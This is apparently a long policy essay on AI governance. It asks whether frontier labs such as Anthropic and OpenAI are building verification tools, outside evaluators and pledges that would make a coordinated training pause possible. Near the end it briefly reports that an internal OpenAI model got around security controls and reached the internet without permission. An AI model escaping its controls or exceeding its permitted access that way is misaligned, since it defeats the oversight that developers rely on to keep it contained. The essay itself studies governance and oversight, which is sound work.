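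Six people with this much access would probably notice if Anthropic stopped training, and if it later started another large training run. A rival would still depend on what METR could publish. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material it cannot share publicly, and an inspector would need those records to confirm a pause. METR could instead report only a conclusion, such as that Anthropic had run no training above an agreed size that month. Anthropic would have little reason to remove such a sentence if it wanted its rivals to believe it had paused.

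METR has already tried something similar with the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic estimated in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

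METR could therefore correct a misleading impression, but readers had to trust its conclusion because Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence. Pacing is also harder to verify than a full halt because, as this case shows, an evaluator has to choose a measure of how much AI speeds up research and estimate what would have happened without AI.

### Would a rival trust METR?

Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic at all. In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was not independent enough, and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who generally have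 a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

The October terms addressed part of this criticism. METR can publish without a veto, and Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company. But Anthropic has roughly 5,600 employees, judging by the LinkedIn figures Trask used to study the July letter, so six evaluators cannot watch everything. A competitor such as xAI, or a lab in China, would also care more about METR's social ties than a member of the public might, and would probably want to help choose the evaluators.

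Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a serious weakness for ordinary safety work, because a company that disliked METR's findings could ask it to leave. It is less serious for a pause if the other labs treat lost access as a sign that work has resumed, as they would under the sample pledge. METR would need advance permission to warn the other labs, and Anthropic has not announced any such permission.

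### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example, and OpenAI announced its first agreements about two months later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each examines only what its agreement with OpenAI covers. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

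Delaying publication might not harm a report on how a model behaves, but it could ruin a report on whether OpenAI had stopped training. If the assessors found a secret training run and waited a month to publish, the other labs would learn of it a month late. A limited scope is also a problem, because an assessor allowed to examine only a model's behaviour or internal workings might never see the company's compute records.

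Both companies admitted outsiders voluntarily and could later reverse that decision. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require frontier labs to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If the bill became law, rivals could rely on evaluators remaining in place, though lawmakers would still have to let the evaluators report whether a lab was training.

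Anthropic and OpenAI already share an evaluator, METR. Alaga and Schuett's plan for a mutual auditor starts from a similar position. For METR to become that auditor, the companies would have to let it inspect their compute records and tell each company whether the other had stopped. Lawyers would also have to settle what information METR could share.

A shared evaluator would be an attractive target for spies because it would hold secrets from several labs. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

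### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. Pichai, Amodei and Musk signed for Google, Anthropic and xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Jensen Huang also signed for Nvidia, the chipmaker. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

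1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

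A lab could satisfy all four layers while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. The outside auditor would be useful in a pause because it would already have some access and a working relationship with the company. But the auditor's job under the accord is to check a lab's safety controls, not to tell rivals about the lab's training.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". A lab that broke its word would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may matter to companies that depend on government goodwill. That gives rivals some assurance about safety controls, but not about a pause.

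The signatories, which include no Chinese company, also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and this may prove more useful than the four layers. The meetings would let five frontier labs and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, discuss technical questions. For example, the labs could ask Nvidia what its chips can already record about the computations they run, without discussing when anyone would pause.

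### Talks about an industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body before the September essays. Hassabis proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The proposed body would test advanced models before companies released them.

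FINRA can fine or ban the firms it supervises. A standards body for AI with similar powers could judge whether labs were complying with a pause, and the labs would not have to create such a body in a hurry after an accident. But the body Rubio-Licht describes would test only models that were ready for release, which is too late to verify a halt to training.

Musk suggested in September that companies should test each other's models before release. He included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and, unusually, "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". His plan has the same timing problem, but it would give rivals experience of examining one another. A lab that would not let a competitor test a finished model is unlikely to show that competitor the records of an unfinished one.

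Testing also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including standards of measurement, ways to report failed tests to the people who need to know, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A pause would need all of these, plus a rule about what happens when a lab fails.

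The labs already had one joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. That October it announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, mainly on testing models. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. This information could warn labs that a pause was needed, but it would not let them check whether the others had stopped.

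Google DeepMind's main public contribution was a design for an institution, while Meta and xAI had mostly contributed signatures and, in Musk's case, a proposal. All of these could help a pause work later. Anthropic had gone further than the others by publishing a tool.

### Slowing down without the others

In his November essay, Amodei described several things Anthropic had done alone. The biggest sacrifice was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called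 six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Besides the 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, it planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and to replace outside software with its own, partly to make its weights harder to steal. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

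These steps show that a lab can hold back planned work, but they do much less to help rivals confirm that it has. Rivals learned of the training delay because Amodei wrote about it, and they could not tell whether Anthropic had been ready to start six weeks earlier. METR's team could check both the delay and the 14-day wait against internal records. Either would be a good trial of how to verify a pause, because it would involve a real restriction with a start and an end, and a mistake would do little damage.

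Better security would also make a pause more worthwhile. If a holdout could steal the latest model from a lab that had stopped, the pause would help the holdout catch up. Anthropic has other reasons to protect its weights, so it would probably be doing this work even if nobody had proposed a pause.

### Could a lab afford to stop?

To be ready for a longer pause, a lab would need enough money to keep paying for chips and staff, useful work for its researchers, and someone with the authority to order a halt. The labs have made some progress on each, mostly for reasons other than preparing for a pause.

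The two leading companies took different approaches to raising money. Anthropic listed its shares in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. It had warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which might make a later halt less of a shock to them, but it now has public shareholders who expect growth. Altman said OpenAI would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also want a return.

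During a pause, a lab could still earn some income by selling its existing models, and it would save money on training, but it would have to keep paying for the chips it had reserved. Neither Lotz nor Deutscher mentions a cash reserve or a plan for staff among the steps Anthropic took. A six-month halt might require them, though a six-week delay does not.

Anthropic has some experience of losing its newest products. According to Fortune (2026), it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in the summer to comply with American export controls. The company survived, but its competitors faced restrictions too, and Anthropic could continue its research. Moving 100 engineers to safety work is also a small rehearsal for a pause, since they make up less than 2% of the company's staff.

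OpenAI has made the most formal commitments on authority. When it changed its corporate structure in 2025, state attorneys general obtained promises about how it would make safety and security decisions, and its nonprofit parent kept control of those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, argues that the promises cover questions such as how quickly OpenAI resumed training after the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the nonprofit could order a halt and decide when it ended, and a state official could ask whether the nonprofit had done its job. But rival labs have no right to enforce the promises, and the promises do not depend on what other labs do.

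### What others have contributed

Much of the design work on pauses has come from people outside the labs. Nonprofits and university researchers wrote the draft treaty and most of the studies of verification methods, and small companies are testing some of those methods on racks of chips. The AI Futures Project spent only "the better part of a week" on its proposals for pacing American companies. A lab would need longer, because its lawyers and engineers would have to check the plan, but the effort required can hardly be the reason for not writing one.

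Hardware and inspectors cost more. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months to study dangerous capabilities, investigate incidents and track recursive self-improvement. That is about 17 times what funders granted in 2024 for one family of hardware controls on AI, but less than a quarter of 1% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was seeking. If the five largest American labs each contributed $20 million a year to shared verification research, the total would be $100 million, still less than the annual budget of the commission that monitors nuclear tests.

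The labs have also asked governments for tools that would help. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Mowshowitz lists among his requests to Congress. As introduced in 2025, it would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to confirm their location. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, but a chip registry for a pause would need the same technology. The July letter asked more broadly for an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI. Two of the companies that had endorsed the letter signed the White House accord, which did not create such an effort.

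Governments have taken other steps, but few were aimed at a pause. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic on the pilot of confidential testing, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat the verification methods that Lucid Computing has been testing. The Trump administration delayed or restricted several models in the summer, with few published rules. It has some power to hold back a release, but that power does not let one lab check another's training.

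The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI after their leaders met in September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline lets one government warn another, but the second has to take the first at its word. When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The dialogue could still give scientists from both countries a mandate to test verification methods together, as the Geneva conference did for seismologists in 1976, without either government first agreeing to a pause.

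## Does waiting without building undermine the labs' argument?

The coordination reply gives a lab a reason to carry on while no joint pause is available. A critic can accept that reason and still ask why the lab has done so little to make one available. The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The lab says that a verified joint pause, or at least the option of one, would be very valuable.
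2. The lab can make such a pause more likely by helping to build what it needs.
3. Helping would cost the lab little compared with the value it describes.
4. The lab does little to help.
5. So either the lab does not believe what it says, or it is failing in a duty.

These premises fit some labs better than others. Anthropic came closest to stating the first when it wrote that it would be "good for the world to have the option" to slow down or pause, but it has also done the most to help create that option. Meta and xAI have done and promised less. Amodei could reject the first premise for a full halt, which he calls undesirable, but not for the slowdown he wants, because rivals would need to verify a slowdown too.

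### Is helping really cheap?

Roger Dearnaley's defence of Anthropic contains numbers that support the third premise. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is rational to ask every lab to slow down while refusing to stop alone. Suppose AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful lab builds it quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. The careful lab would then make things worse by dropping out.

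The same reasoning implies that a joint pause is worth a lot of effort. Suppose a pause would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 90%, and one lab's work on verification made the pause one percentage point more likely. That work would raise the chance of a good outcome by a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. If a bad outcome would wipe out the company, the work would be worth about $1.5 billion to Anthropic's shareholders alone. Even a tenth of that would be $150 million, several times the $20 million a year that each lab would pay towards a $100 million research programme.

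This calculation leaves out the profits shareholders would lose during a pause and the secrets a lab would have to show inspectors. A lab might decide that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit. In that case, it is held back by its reluctance to pause or be inspected rather than by the price of research, and more money for verification would not change its mind.

### Insincerity and neglect

The objection could show that a lab is insincere or that it is neglectful, and critics often treat these as the same conclusion. An insincere lab says it would join a verified pause but would find a reason to refuse. A neglectful lab would join but has not done its share of the work needed to make joining possible. Pressure from staff or customers might get either kind of lab to do more of that work, but an insincere one would still look for a way out when the time came to pause. A lab can also be both,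 and a company with thousands of employees may include some who badly want a pause and others who hope it never happens.

Neither charge proves that the lab should pause alone. An insincere lab has a bad motive for saying that a lone pause achieves little, but the claim may still be true. A lab that neglects coordination is like a farmer who skips every meeting about a shared flood wall. The wall will work only if each farmer along the river builds a section. The farmer is letting the neighbours down, but a single section would still not keep the water out, so the farmer has a duty to attend the meetings, not to build alone.

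Neglect does weaken the coordination reply in another way. The last step of the reply is that labs cannot enter a joint pause because nobody has the tools to check compliance. That excuse gets weaker the longer a lab waits without helping to build them. In June 2026 a lab could fairly say that the tools did not exist. If it says the same in 2028, after doing nothing when it could have helped, it will be partly responsible for their absence.

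### Does a lab have a duty to help?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls thought people have some "natural" duties whether or not they have promised anything. One is to support just institutions that already exist and "to further just arrangements not yet established", at least when this can be done "without too much cost to ourselves". On this view, a lab can have a duty to help build a fair way of pausing even if it never offered to pause.

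Rawls was writing about people and the basic institutions of a society, so applying his duty to a deal between companies is a stretch. The duty also covers only just arrangements. A pause that protects billions of people from a risk they never agreed to has a good claim to be just, but a lab would have no duty to further one designed to keep today's leader in front. Because Rawls limits the duty by its cost, it would be hard to argue that it requires a lab to risk its business by stopping alone, but it could easily require the lab to pay for some research.

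When only a group can pause, it is unclear who has the duty to do so. No single lab can bring about a joint pause, and "the frontier labs" have no board or chief executive to decide for all of them. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that a group with no way of making decisions cannot have a duty to act. Its members can instead have duties to take steps towards forming a group that could act, and that group would then have the duty.

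Suppose a swimmer is drowning and the only boat is too heavy for one person to launch. None of the strangers on the beach has a duty to launch it alone, because none of them can. But each should call to the others and take hold of the boat. Someone who only points out that one person can't launch it is still failing the swimmer, even though the claim is true.

Holly Lawford-Smith likewise argues in *What 'We'?* (2015) that it is a mistake to assign obligations to uncoordinated groups. In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (2016), she and Collins argue that organised groups can have the same kinds of obligations as individual people. A company is an organised group, so on their view a lab can have a duty to help form the larger group that could pause.

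How much this duty requires depends on how likely the others are to respond. A stranger on an empty beach can do little more than shout. Before 2026, a lab that wanted a joint pause had little sign that any rival would join, and announcing its own willingness might have been enough. In September, the leaders of four labs endorsed slowing down. Each now has more reason to think the others would respond to practical steps, so the duty requires more.

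The charge of neglect therefore applies even to labs that have said almost nothing and so cannot be accused of insincerity. Critics have concentrated on Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and more than 1,000 people have signed, objects that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The contrast it draws between Anthropic's words and conduct is fair. But if critics attack only the labs that talk about danger, the other labs, which owe the same help, will learn to keep quiet.

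### How much should low effort count against a lab?

A lab that does little to build a verified pause may be insincere, or it may be sincere but distracted or blocked. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with even odds that a lab is sincere, meaning that it would keep its word and join such a pause. The observer thinks a sincere lab would do little to build one 40% of the time, and an insincere lab 90% of the time. Seeing the lab do little should then lower the observer's estimate that it is sincere from 50% to about 31%.

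Suppose there are 100 sincere labs and 100 insincere ones. Then 40 of the sincere labs and 90 of the insincere ones would do little, 130 in total. If the observer knows only that a lab has done little, the chance that it is sincere is 40 in 130, or about 31%. That is well below the initial 50%, but far from proof of bad faith.

Outside obstacles weaken the evidence. If the law, other governments or uncooperative rivals mean that 80% of sincere labs would do little, then 80 of the 170 labs that do little are sincere, or about 47%, so the observer has learned almost nothing. The table also shows what the same numbers imply about a lab that makes a substantial effort.

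| | Chance the lab is sincere if it does little | Chance the lab is sincere if it does a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Few outside obstacles | 31% | 86% |
| Serious outside obstacles | 47% | 67% |

A lab can therefore gain more trust by building than it loses by waiting. The result also depends on how much someone trusted the lab to begin with. Someone who started at 80% confidence would drop to 64% if the lab faced few obstacles and to 78% if it faced serious ones, so two reasonable people can disagree about the same record.

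Whether obstacles excuse a lab depends on what it has failed to do. A lab cannot send inspectors to a data centre in China, so not having done so is no evidence that it is insincere. But a lab needs little help to publish the terms on which it would pause, so one that has not published them deserves less benefit of the doubt.

Anthropic's delay to its next model is harder to interpret. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time for later stages of their development. Outsiders cannot rule this out. A third commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside would probably expose such a public lie. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One day's trading can have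 many causes, and Amodei could not have counted on the rise. But if investors reward short delays, an insincere lab would announce them too, and observers should give them less weight in future.

### The labs' replies

#### Governments must build it

OpenAI has argued since June that elected governments, not individual labs, should set the pace of AI development. Only governments can sign treaties, and a law is the surest way to bind a reluctant American competitor.

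But leading politicians have handed the responsibility back to the labs. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and said on television that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The labs and the government's leaders are waiting for each other to act, much as each lab is waiting for its rivals.

An executive order in June set up a voluntary federal programme in which officials can examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with other trusted partners. But because the programme covers finished models, it would not show one lab whether another had stopped training.

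A lab that really thinks this is a job for governments can make the job easier by drafting the technical rules, offering its own data centres for trials and publicly agreeing to be the first company inspected. OpenAI evidently has the staff to write detailed policy, because on 2 June it published what Khan (2026) describes as a full framework for governing frontier AI in the United States. Labs cannot finish the work alone because part of it belongs to governments, but that does not explain why they would leave their own part undone.

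#### Rivals would not trust a verifier built by a lab

Good evidence supports this reply. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that sceptics regard METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as "a non-starter for competitors". Many safety organisations employ former lab staff, and some accept free use of the labs' models.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf raises a further problem with how embedded evaluators would be paid. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees they work beside earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn as much, he thinks the money will come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires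 banks to have those supervisors. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

These arguments are strong against a verifier that one lab chooses, pays for and can dismiss, but weaker against tools that rivals can test themselves. A competitor can check published code, or hire its own experts to attack a sensor, without trusting Anthropic. Labs could also pay into a common fund run by people none of them appointed, and each could nominate an inspector to visit the others. Olson reports that several people with ties to Washington are considering starting evaluation groups, so the labs may soon have more candidates. Distrust is a reason to build the system jointly and to start early, because rivals will need time to look for flaws.

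#### The law forbids agreement

A lab can cite competition law to explain why it has not signed an agreement with its rivals to pause. Joint research carries much less legal risk, so the law does not explain why a lab has not studied how to verify such an agreement.

#### A pause had little use before current models

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, but he believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

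Labs needed to prepare for a pause before they had reason to begin one, though he may be right that a pause in 2023 would have wasted their time. Methods that would satisfy a rival state take perhaps one to three years to engineer, so labs that wanted them in 2026 had to start between 2023 and 2025. Even in 2023, Anthropic thought it might have to pause, since its policy that year promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

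Waiting a little has some merit. Engineers in 2023 would probably have concentrated on large training runs and might have paid too little attention to finished models doing research. Some of their work would now be out of date. That risk would have justified a small programme in 2023, which the labs could have expanded as models improved.

#### Work began in 2026

Anthropic's best reply is that since June it has published a working prototype and opened its offices to outside evaluators. Five months is not long to develop a new kind of inspection, and the second row of the table is probably fairer to Anthropic than the first.

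But AI has kept improving in the meantime. According to Ortutay, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continues, the models will improve as much during six months of slow work on verification as they previously did in a year.

Some of what is missing would also have taken very little time. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic did not answer a magazine's questions about how a brake on AI development would work. By December it had still not named the labs that would have to join or said what proof it would accept. Answering those questions takes decisions more than research. The reply also does not apply to labs that did not start in 2026.

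### Could a lab simply stop?

Some critics think the labs overstate how hard the problem is. In September, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, because they were the frontier. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was "to agree not to build it". Sacks also told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver and for an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability.

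The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a more precise version in June, in posts reproduced by Willison (2026). The lab with the best model would bar itself from using that model to develop frontier AI, while everyone else could use it freely. Howard wrote that, by definition, the frontier would then not advance. He does not want AI to slow down, but he argued that a lab that does, and has the best model, can start by restricting itself.

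Howard's rule would be a convincing sacrifice, but it would not stop frontier models from improving. The second-placed lab could still use the best model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that lab, and a third could overtake it. The lead would keep changing hands, which might ease Howard's worry about concentrated power.

Sacks is right for a limited time. Amodei puts the usual gap between the top American labs at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months. If the leading lab stopped, the frontier would not advance until the next lab caught up, perhaps a few months later. If all the leading American labs stopped, the world might gain six to 12 months. That time would be useful, and labs have shown that they can take some of it. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got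 around security controls and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The coordination reply justifies refusing a two-year pause much better than it justifies refusing a two-month one.

A moral argument for stopping goes further than Sacks does. Dearnaley writes that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15% to 25%. In ordinary life, "someone else would have done it" is a poor defence for exposing other people to a risk of that size. If this argument is right, a lab should stop regardless of what its rivals do. But it would apply equally to a lab that had worked hard on verification, so it is separate from the objection about waiting without building.

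Amodei answers that the danger depends on how carefully developers work, unlike the fixed odds on a set of dice. If so, a careful lab could lower the risk by staying in the race. But Felstead notes that every lab may believe it is the careful one. If two labs each think AI would be safer in their own hands than in the other's, at least one is wrong, and both will keep going.

### Does self-interest explain the labs' behaviour?

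Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way. This argument is more persuasive than an accusation of lying because it does not require hypocrisy, since people who sincerely fear a technology can still put off for years the steps that would most harm their own interests.

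Anthropic's record partly supports him. In February, after competition had increased, the company dropped its promise to pause on its own. Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, finds it notable that the June offer came days after Anthropic had filed to sell shares. On the day it appeared, the *Financial Times* also reported that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to help use its Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. Hahn does not think either fact disqualifies the proposal, but he would look closely at any rules built around the leading labs' preferences.

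However, Anthropic has made some sacrifices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. A company that cared only about winning would probably not do that during a close race.

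Self-interest can also make a pledge easier to believe. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thinks that concern about safety motivates the call for pacing, but that slower progress would also ease business problems caused by rapid model improvement. If he is right, this should reassure a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that suits it. Customers and regulators have more reason to worry, since a slowdown that suits every lab may be bad for everyone else.

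But the labs would not benefit equally. A slowdown could freeze the leaders' advantage, as Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have argued, and a lab in third place might see a joint pause as a way of keeping it there. Karpf's argument is therefore most useful for judging which efforts deserve credit. Anthropic's prototype for proving which model answered a question has commercial uses, so a purely selfish lab might have built it anyway. A self-interested leader would be much less likely to publish binding terms that let others keep it paused.

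### What if nobody could enforce a pause?

A more radical criticism is that building would be futile. The Internet Governance Project, a research group led by Milton Mueller, argues that a moratorium would need every government and company in the industry to comply, and some do not want to. Even if others could reliably detect a breach, they would have no way to enforce the agreement against a powerful country that refused. The group also draws on its own attempt to promote a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks. It found that the obstacle was getting rival states to commit to an institution that might require them to share data and give up an advantage, rather than knowing what to build.

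The nuclear test ban supports this view. Governments built a working monitoring network, but the treaty it serves has still not taken effect. Hahn reaches a similar conclusion about AI because he thinks competition between the United States and China makes compliance strategically irrational for both. The Council on Foreign Relations calls Anthropic's proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

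But a pause does not always need an enforcer. In the two-lab example, each lab could punish the other only by going back to work, and that was enough once each had a good chance of detecting a breach. If both sides would rather pause together than race, detection can achieve much of what Mueller's group expects from enforcement. Enforcement becomes essential when a party would race no matter what the others did. The federal government could also enforce a pause among American labs.

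Predictions about who would refuse are also uncertain. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for one. Musk's public position changed faster than Giansiracusa expected, though Giansiracusa may still be right, since endorsing a slowdown doesn't commit Musk to one.

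Suppose, though, that Mueller's group is correct and no joint pause will ever hold. The second premise of the objection then fails, because a lab neglects nothing by not trying to make an impossible pause more likely. But the coordination reply also fails, because a lab cannot justify continuing until a joint pause becomes available if it knows that one never will. It would have to defend developing AI with no prospect of a pause, or consider what it should do alone. A lab that privately shared Mueller's view while offering to pause with others would also be misleading the public.

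A lab can have a reason to build even if it isn't confident of success. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of a pause by one percentage point was enough to justify the expense. That reasoning holds even if a joint pause is unlikely, and fails only if the chance is very close to zero.

### A standard nobody can meet

A conditional pledge may never have to be kept if its condition is strict enough. Read literally, Anthropic's June condition that no bad actor could jump ahead in secret requires certainty about every possible hidden project, which no inspection system has ever provided.

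A pledge's expected cost is the cost of pausing multiplied by the chance that the lab will have to pause. If a six-month pause would cost a lab $20 billion and the condition for pausing has a 10% chance of being met, the expected cost is $2 billion, enough to make a lab think hard before pledging. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $2 million, less than many advertising campaigns cost. A higher standard of proof makes the condition less likely to be met. Rivals and the public should therefore believe the pledge less as the standard rises, because an insincere lab can afford to make it.

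A lab may be sincere in demanding strong evidence before it pauses, because pausing on weak evidence could hand the lead to a rival that cheats. Anthropic has good reason to fear that. But an insincere lab could make the same demand. Asking both labs for a number would distinguish them. A cautious lab could say, for example, that it would pause if independent testers found that the checks caught at least half of all attempts to hide a large training run. In the two-lab example, that rate was high enough for a lab to pause if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do so. Once a lab has published such a figure, others can try to meet it, and the lab will find it embarrassing to ask for more.

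A pause also needs clear conditions for ending. Hahn asks what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, and who would confirm it. Without an answer, he writes, "a pause is merely a deferral". A rival also has little reason to join a pause if it cannot tell when it will be free to leave.

### What would proportionate effort look like?

A lab that takes its own statements seriously would start with the easiest step, publishing terms as specific as those in the sample pledge. Drafting them would take weeks of staff time and would not slow the lab's research.

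Anthropic could also let METR tell the public whether the delayed pretraining run had started before January, and would give up almost nothing by doing so. OpenAI could do the same with its next delay. Rivals who found such a statement unconvincing could say what further evidence they needed.

Anthropic could easily afford to fund work on verification. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, and 0.1% of that, $81 million, is more than METR raised in commitments in the six months to August. People would trust the work more if the money went to a fund that Anthropic did not control. Anthropic could also assign staff. If a tenth of the 100 or more employees now moving to safety work turned to verification full time, that would be at least ten people, compared with the two Anthropic employees who co-wrote its November prototype. They would need a working data centre hall where outside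 experts could try to evade the proposed checks, because nobody yet knows how often those checks would catch a lab determined to cheat.

Google and OpenAI can afford similar contributions. Meta and xAI have done less so far, and could begin by accepting another lab's published terms or explaining which terms they reject. Each company could report every six months on what it has spent and what the testers found, so that outsiders would not have to rely on press releases.

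No lab has to keep helping to build a coordinated pause forever. If a lab had published its terms, opened its records and paid its share, and its rivals still refused to take part, it would have met any reasonable duty to help. It could then say it was waiting for the others and have evidence to support that claim.
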